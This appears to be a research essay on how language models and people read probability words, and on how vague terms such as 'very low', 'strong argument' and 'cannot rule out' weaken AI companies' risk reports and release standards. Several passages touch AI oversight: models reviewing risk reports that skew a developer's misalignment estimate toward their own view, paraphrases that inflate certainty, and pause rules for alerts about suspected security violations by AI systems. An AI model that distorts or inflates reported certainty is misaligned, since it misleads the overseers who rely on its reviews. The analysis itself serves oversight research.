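In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on eleven words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small free ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt contained one phrase and asked for the probability that the event would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers sent each prompt ten times and compared the average answers with a 1990 benchmark by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, who combined 20 studies of how people read such phrases.

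The models put the phrases in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the word's meaning among people ranged from 17 to 89 per cent.

The models generally gave the phrases higher numbers than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". This was true of "likely" and "probable" as well as negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", though the paper's abstract mentions the bias only for the negative words. The excess was about 2.1 points larger for the negative words (p = 0.05), a difference that Petridis and colleagues treat as suggestive.

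Adding the averages for opposite words gives a way to measure the bias. If "unlikely" and "likely" were mirror images, their averages would add up to 100, but they add up to 85 in the human benchmark and about 96 among the models. The models therefore put the two words about 5 points too high on average, relative to the human benchmark. For "very unlikely" and "very likely", the same calculation gives only about 1.4 points.

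Even this may overstate the bias, because the benchmark comes from studies done before 1990. The median answers for the same two words in Kucharski's recent quiz add up to 95, almost the same as the models' total. Medians and averages are not strictly comparable, but the models may be closer to present-day readers than to the people in those older studies.

Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, which made most models more consistent from one attempt to the next but increased the differences between models. Asking for explanations also produced some strange mistakes. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, once gave "impossible" a 90 per cent chance. Another, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it had estimated how often the wording of the prompt would occur in ordinary text.

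### From a number to a word and back

A model has to turn estimates into words when it drafts a report, and words back into estimates when it reviews one. Petridis and colleagues tested both steps. They gave a model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. Each model did this 150 times. If a model turns 12 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 8 points.

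| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| *Answering 50 every time* | *25.0* |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than a program that always answers 50, and Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger models usually did better. In the GPT-5 family, the average error was 4.6 points for the full-sized model, 9.0 for the mini version and 26.8 for the nano version.

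A model that uses few distinct numbers cannot avoid some error. GPT-5.4 used only nine, so its average error would have been about 2.8 points even if it had used them perfectly. Its actual average error was 5.0 points.

An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for an event with a 60 per cent chance, but it would turn a risk of 0.5 per cent into one of 5 per cent. Petridis and colleagues drew their numbers evenly from the whole scale, so very few were that low, and the models could answer only in whole numbers. So even GPT-5.5's score is little evidence that a model can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk when it puts them into words.

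The upward bias would have opposite effects on drafting and reviewing. Suppose a model treats "unlikely" as 25 per cent and people treat it as 20. When the model reviews a report that people wrote, it will overestimate the risk they meant. When people read a report that the model drafted, they will underestimate the risk the model estimated. If the same model drafts and reviews the report, its review will not catch this mismatch, and human readers will still underestimate the risk.

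### Why some studies find larger differences

Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California and two colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the journal *npj Complexity*. Kejriwal's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80 per cent chance when a human reader takes it to mean about 65 per cent. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, the university's account of the study, reports that the models differed significantly from people on 13 of 17 phrases. The differences were largest for middling words such as "likely" and "probable", and small for extremes such as "almost no chance". The older GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4.

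This conflicts less with the work of Petridis and colleagues than it seems to, because both teams found that models read "likely" as a higher probability than people did, and a count of significant differences does not show how large they are. The size of the gap depends partly on which people the models are compared with. The average for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 73 per cent, and using that as the human figure would cut Kejriwal's gap from 15 points to 7.

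The tasks and models also differed. Kejriwal's team put the phrases into dozens of scenarios, some of them in Chinese, and tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0. Changing "they" to "he" or "she" made the models' estimates vary less, and switching from English to Chinese often changed the estimates themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave the models no scenario, so their results would not show effects like these.

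In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) used another measure, the chance that an answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. GPT-4 scored 24.4 per cent and individual people scored 17.6 per cent, so the model agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. People's answers were scattered, and GPT-4 usually gave one of the most common ones.

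For the same reason, ten reviews from one model are less independent than reviews from ten people. They may agree closely because they all come from the same source, and an evaluation team could easily mistake that agreement for a consensus.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. It gives "very likely" a value of 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for people, and "likely" a value of 0.000 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for people. If these values were readings of the words, they would mean that GPT-4o treats "likely" as impossible.

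Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using uncertainty phrases from a list, without asking it what the phrases meant. They recorded which answers were right and used a computer program to find the value for each phrase that best predicted whether an answer was correct. The low value for "very likely" therefore reflects how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase, not the probability it associates with the phrase. Similarly, a doctor who uses "very likely" to mean 85 per cent and is right a third of the time understands the phrase but is badly calibrated.

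The value of exactly zero is also somewhat suspect. It would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used "likely" on its own. The training set had only 300 questions from each collection, so some phrases may have appeared very rarely.

Duan and colleagues' results matter more for drafting reports than for reading them. The researchers gave GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems confidence scores, based on the meanings people give the probability phrases it used. Its right answers scored higher than its wrong ones less than half the time, so the phrases were slightly worse than chance as a guide to accuracy. They were a better guide on science questions. An evaluation team that lets a model choose its own probability words would need to check them against the model's accuracy in the same subject.

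### When a model already has a view

A reviewer needs to understand what a report claims before judging whether the claim is right. Belem and colleagues tested whether models can separate these two steps.

They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Nobody could know whether these statements were true, so the answers should depend only on the phrase. They then used statements that are plainly true or false, such as claims about capital cities. If a speaker thinks it is "likely" that a certain city is a country's capital, the reader should give the same number whether or not the speaker is right.

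Models often failed to do this. Across the six best-performing models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For the word "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency much more weakly. In a second test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements. The difference was 17 points for one version of Llama 3.

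The same thing happened in writing when Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each of which had found something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main cause of climate change, but it mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. It had been asked to describe what the scientists believed, and it changed how sure they were. Many readers would still prefer the second headline to one that reported the invented finding accurately, since vaccines do not cause autism.

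In a review of a risk report, this kind of error would hide disagreement. Suppose a developer writes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and means 10 per cent, and the reviewing model's own estimate is 2 per cent. If that estimate leads the model to read the phrase as 4 per cent, a fivefold disagreement will look like a twofold one, and the model may agree with the developer. A model whose own estimate is 30 per cent could make the opposite mistake, reading "very unlikely" as 20 per cent and objecting less strongly than it should. Giving a number beside the phrase would make both errors less likely.

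This inference comes from trivia questions and may not hold for risk reports. Models have firm answers about capital cities but perhaps not about hidden misalignment, so the pull could be weaker. It could also be stronger when Claude reviews claims about Claude. The ten models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but not on statements that could be true or false.

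### Summaries that sound more certain

Models can also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that this happened in up to 75 per cent of outputs for some models, and that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a small model turned a radiologist's tentative impression into a definite finding. By the fifth paraphrase of a medical text, the tendency to raise certainty had grown by 13 to 20 percentage points. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

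Adding certainty to a risk report usually makes it more reassuring. "Our arguments likely support a rating of very low" could become "the risk is very low", which keeps the rating but drops the doubt about it. This could happen more than once as test results become a draft, then a summary for executives, then a news story. A number would probably survive these rewrites better than "likely", but *From 'May' to 'Is'* studied phrases like "may" and did not compare them with percentages.

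### Phrases from risk reports

None of these experiments used text from a risk report, and ordinary lists of probability words fit such reports badly. Duan and colleagues compiled a table of 115 phrases from studies of people. It puts "very low chance" at 14 per cent and "non-negligible chance" at 60, each based on 27 people. They average the values when an answer contains two phrases, so a program that applied their rule to Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" would produce 37 per cent, which nobody at the company can have meant. The table also has no phrase for risks between 0 ("impossible") and 5.2 per cent ("highly improbable").

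*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more serious or the user sounded anxious.

The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest Claude model that Petridis and colleagues tested, is several releases older than the models in Anthropic's August report. Newer models may be more consistent, since larger ones did better in the round-trip test. But the upward bias did not reliably disappear in larger models, so an evaluation team would have to test the model it uses.

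### Supplying a scale

If models disagree about what a probability word means, the obvious remedy is to put a translation table in the prompt or a number beside the word in the text. There seems to be no direct test of whether either makes models agree. Kejriwal recommends that AI systems ask users what they mean by a vague term, or show users how the system is interpreting it, but his team did not test this.

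The closest work is about how models write probability words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that assigns each hedging phrase a fixed numerical range, based on a review of how people read 35 common expressions. The method estimates a model's confidence by comparing its answer with other answers it gives to the same question, then trains the model to use the phrase whose range includes that estimate. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, this improved the match between models' hedging and their confidence. A model trained to write with one scale might still misread a report that uses another.

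The experiment by Petridis and colleagues gives slight evidence that a scale in the prompt would help. Their prompt defined 0 as an event that will definitely not happen, 50 as one that is equally likely either way, and 100 as one that definitely will happen. The models agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", which match those definitions. But most of them would probably have given the same answers without the definitions, because those phrases are hard to misread. A proper test would define "unlikely" or "very low", which models could more easily interpret differently.

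## What carries over from jurors to evaluation teams

The case for applying the juror experiments to AI risk reports has four steps:

1. Mock jurors who received standards of proof only as undefined phrases reached much the same verdicts under each.
2. AI companies often rate risks in words that they do not define.
3. The people who write, review and read these ratings resemble mock jurors in the ways that matter.
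4. They will therefore blur the levels too, and numbers would help them.

The last step contains two claims, and the second could be false even if the first is true. Woody and Greene's mock jurors reached the same verdicts under every standard of proof, whether or not it included a number. The claim about AI companies is fairly well supported, since Anthropic has published no scale for "low" and "very low", but the rest needs more testing.

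### Verbal standards outside the courtroom

MacCoun's students had already shown that jurors can respond to standards explained in words. A much larger study, *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025), supports him and also covers decisions outside the law. Its 5,468 participants each received one short scenario and were asked for a yes-or-no decision. In the legal scenarios, they decided whether someone had committed a wrongdoing. In the medical, scientific and financial scenarios, they decided questions such as whether a patient had a genetic disorder.

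Each scenario gave the strength of the evidence as a probability between 20 and 100 per cent. Participants then read a verbal definition of one of two legal standards, or received no standard and used their own judgement. Hartsough and colleagues worked out how strong the evidence had to seem before half of the participants said yes. In a separate experiment, 72 people used the same instructions to decide whether some of the dots on a screen were moving together.

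| Setting | No standard | Preponderance | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scenarios | 55.1% | 60.7% | 82.6% |
| Other scenarios | 36.1% | 52.2% | 66.1% |
| Moving dots | 51.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

The two standards came out in the right order in every setting, so the first step of the argument holds at most for phrases that nobody explains. But the gap between them was about 22 points in the legal scenarios and 14 in the other written ones, while the usual legal reading puts them about 40 points apart. An evaluation team's work has more in common with a medical or scientific decision than with a trial. The team might therefore keep two verbal standards in order but treat them as closer together than jurors do. (Part of the difference may come from the wording. In the legal scenarios the probability was that the evidence came from the suspect, and in the others it was the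 probability of the very thing that participants had to judge.)

These participants also had an advantage over real jurors, because someone who reads "80 per cent" does not have to work out how strong the evidence is. Kagehiro and Stanton expressed the standard in numbers and the evidence in words, whereas Hartsough and colleagues did the opposite. Decisions followed the standard in both studies, so putting a number on either the standard or the evidence may help, though neither team varied both.

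### Acting and believing

A juror uses a standard of proof to decide when to act, but "unlikely" only describes a belief, and the reader still has to decide what to do about it. Decision theorists tie the standard to preferences among the consequences, as *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* explains. The meaning of "unlikely" involves no such preferences, so two people can agree that a flood is unlikely and disagree about whether to build a wall.

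The juror result therefore does not apply directly to probability words. Jurors failed to change their decisions when the standard changed. An evaluation team would fail in a similar way if it approved releases equally often whether a report rated the risk "low" or "very low".

A decision about release needs both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is tolerable. Suppose a report calls a risk "very low", and the company may release a system if its risk is "acceptable". People could read each term in two ways:

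| | "Acceptable" means below 0.5% | "Acceptable" means below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low" means 0.1% | Release | Release |
| "Very low" means 2% | Hold back | Release |

The company's staff will still disagree if it states that the risk is 2 per cent but leaves "acceptable" undefined, or if it defines "acceptable" as below 0.5 per cent but describes the risk only as "very low". They are guaranteed to reach the same decision only if the company gives numbers for both the risk and the acceptable level.

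A court or a company can set a limit on risk by rule, so a limit of 0.5 per cent may be unwise but cannot be inaccurate. Someone has to estimate the risk itself, and the estimate may be badly wrong. The 1985 experiments put numbers on standards, so they are evidence for numerical limits, but they give no reason to expect numerical estimates of catastrophic risk to be accurate.

### Specialists who meet the same words repeatedly

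Evaluators see "low" and "very low" in report after report, whereas most jurors decide only one case. Judges are a better comparison because they are specialists who apply the same phrases for years. In Simon's survey, judges' average figures for the civil and criminal standards were much further apart than jurors'.

It is less clear that experience with the words explains this. Hartsough and colleagues point out that judges and legal scholars commonly describe and even teach the standards as probabilities, although most jurisdictions forbid judges to give jurors the same figures. Judges may be able to tell the standards apart because they have learned numerical anchors for them. If so, their example is a reason to give numbers even to specialists such as evaluators, who have no agreed figure for "very low" to learn.

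Experts also differ a good deal in how they interpret these terms. Judges disagreed widely about what "reasonable suspicion" means, though they apply it regularly, and the Canadian intelligence analysts interpreted probability terms differently from the official tables. Practice should help most when people find out that they were wrong, but an evaluator could use "very low" in their own sense for years without anything happening to correct it.

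Unlike jurors in a court that declines to define reasonable doubt, evaluators can ask what a word means. Anthropic expects to spend time answering questions from outside reviewers, who could ask what probability the company had in mind.

However, jurors all hear the same evidence. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it may divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. Two reviewers who have read different sections could both call a risk "low", mean different things by it, and never find out.

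### Does discussion narrow the spread?

Companies also make these decisions in groups. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

Averaging alone should make group decisions vary less than individual ones. Among the judges Seltzer and colleagues surveyed, figures for reasonable doubt had a standard deviation of 7 points. If random panels of five such judges averaged their figures, the panel averages would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. This would happen even if no judge understood the standard any better, and the averages would keep any error that most of the judges shared. Colleagues at one company are also not a random sample, so they may settle on a common reading of "acceptable" that another company's committee would find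 shocking.

Evidence from real discussions is mixed. MacCoun's mock juries became more lenient after talking, but his data could not show whether talking weakened or strengthened the effect of the standard of proof. Working in a team made forecasters somewhat more precise. But experts in the Delphi survey still disagreed sharply about catastrophe after three rounds, and few people changed their minds during the 2022 forecasting tournament.

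Those experts and forecasters could see that they disagreed because they gave numbers, whereas Sherman Kent's colleagues had agreed only on a phrase. A committee discussing whether a risk is "very low" is more likely to find its disagreements if each member writes down a number beforehand.

### Probabilities near zero

The standards of proof that helped jurors in 1985 were stated as 51, 71 and 91 per cent. A juror who is just sure enough to meet them has a 49, 29 or 9 per cent chance of being wrong, so the loosest standard allows about five times the chance of error that the strictest does. By comparison, two readers of "very low" can take it to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

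Kagehiro thought percentages helped because jurors already know the scale. Few people have the same feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so a number that small might help an evaluation team less than "71 per cent" helped a juror. It would still let the team compare an estimate with a limit. Hartsough and colleagues did not test evidence weaker than 20 per cent in their written scenarios, so their results don't show whether very small numbers are less helpful.

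Hartsough and colleagues found that some participants who had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt declined to say yes even when the evidence seemed irrefutable. They suggest that people may dislike accepting absolute proof. An evaluator asked whether a danger has been completely ruled out may hesitate for the same reason. That caution could be useful, but colleagues who take "ruled out" less literally would approve the same system.

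### The standards in AI safety frameworks

The closest counterpart to a standard of proof is the level of assurance a company requires before it releases a system or continues to develop it. Anthropic describes this in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI describes its approach to severe risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

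| Framework | Standard | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | "A strong argument" that a given harm will not happen or become significantly more likely | None |
| Anthropic's policy, for threats from highly capable AI systems | "Very high evidentiary standards" | None |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None |
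| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | None |

OpenAI does give numbers for the size of the harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risks in the newer document include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could compare these estimates with a limit, but it does not state one.

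Anthropic used to describe its standard as a level of risk. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and Anthropic still promised in May 2025 to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The current standard describes the quality of an argument instead. A probability fits the old wording easily but fits "strong argument" less well, because that phrase could mean either that little risk remains or that the evidence is good. The second meaning is closer to confidence than to likelihood.

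Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet specify which tests and safeguards future systems will need. It instead asks for a convincing case and leaves the method open. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

Until they do, each company judges its own safety case. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company can always produce a "self-convincing safety case" if releasing the system matters enough to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that, for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse and misalignment, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Jurors have no stake in the verdict, so experiments with mock jurors offer little guidance on this conflict of interest. A numerical limit would only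 partly solve the problem, because a company that wanted to release a system could lower its estimate of the risk instead of loosening its standard.

The vagueness of "strong argument" could also weaken Anthropic's obligation to the public, if the company reads the phrase strictly. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their precautions, delaying its own work if necessary. Suppose the competitors think a remaining risk of 1 per cent is low enough for a strong argument, but Anthropic thinks it must be no more than 0.1 per cent. By Anthropic's reading, the competitors have not met the condition, so the promise does not apply.

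### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its standard for "Critical" cyber capability to Astra, a model it was developing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company had announced it "cannot rule out" this level and was slowing the model's development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and stated in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

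These phrases suggest a rising probability but not how high it was at any point. "Cannot rule out" would fit a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. Even so, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Doubt therefore counts against the model, whereas in a criminal trial it favours the defendant.

Taken literally, the standard would apply to every model, because nobody can completely rule out anything about a complicated system. In practice, OpenAI must treat a risk as ruled out once its probability falls below some threshold. Its staff could set that threshold at 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and readers could not tell which from the phrase "rule out".

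OpenAI introduced two more verbal standards that month. It now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training, without specifying how much stronger. Cicchini's comparison of the legal standards likewise ranks them without specifying how far apart they are. The second standard applies to alerts about the most serious suspected security violations by OpenAI's AI systems. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, but OpenAI did not express the required certainty as a number.

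That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose one team lets an activity continue when it is 90 per cent sure that the alert is false, and another waits until it is 99.9 per cent sure. If both teams are well calibrated and only just meet their thresholds each time, the first will let through about 100 real violations in every 1,000 alerts it dismisses, and the second about one. Later investigation should show which alerts were real, so these judgements could be checked fairly soon, unlike estimates of catastrophe.

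### How well the juror evidence fits

The juror experiments are more relevant to these standards than to words like "unlikely", because in both settings a small group applies a standard set by a rule to disputed evidence and answers yes or no. A company that replaced "acceptable levels" with a number would make nearly the same change that Kagehiro and Stanton made to their jury instructions.

But mock-juror experiments mostly compare different standards, while a company usually applies one. Its main problem is probably that different people demand different levels of assurance under the same phrase, which verdicts do not measure. Whether people can tell standards apart matters more when a company has several levels, as Anthropic does with "strong argument" and "very high evidentiary standards".

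A company also could not adopt the legal figures. An evaluator who was 91 per cent sure that a system was safe would be accepting a 9 per cent chance that it was dangerous. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" would be a reckless standard for preventing a global catastrophe, even though it is the strictest standard in court.

Evaluators may not raise their standard unless told to, even when they know how much is at stake. In another experiment, Hartsough and colleagues told participants what consequences a "yes" would have for the person concerned, such as $10,000 or $100,000 in legal or medical expenses, or one year or ten of imprisonment or incapacity. The larger expenses and longer periods had no detectable effect on the strength of evidence that participants required, although people in a separate survey rated them as clearly more severe.

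The effect should have been large according to the threshold formula. If the two kinds of error start out equally bad and a wrong "yes" becomes ten times worse, the threshold should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. The formula may not fit the legal scenarios well, because a longer sentence can also suggest a more serious offence, which makes a wrong "no" worse too. That explanation works less well for medical bills. Each participant saw only one consequence for a given scenario, so nobody could compare it with a milder or more severe one. A reviewer with a single risk report is in much the same position, and may need the company to state how strict the standard should be.
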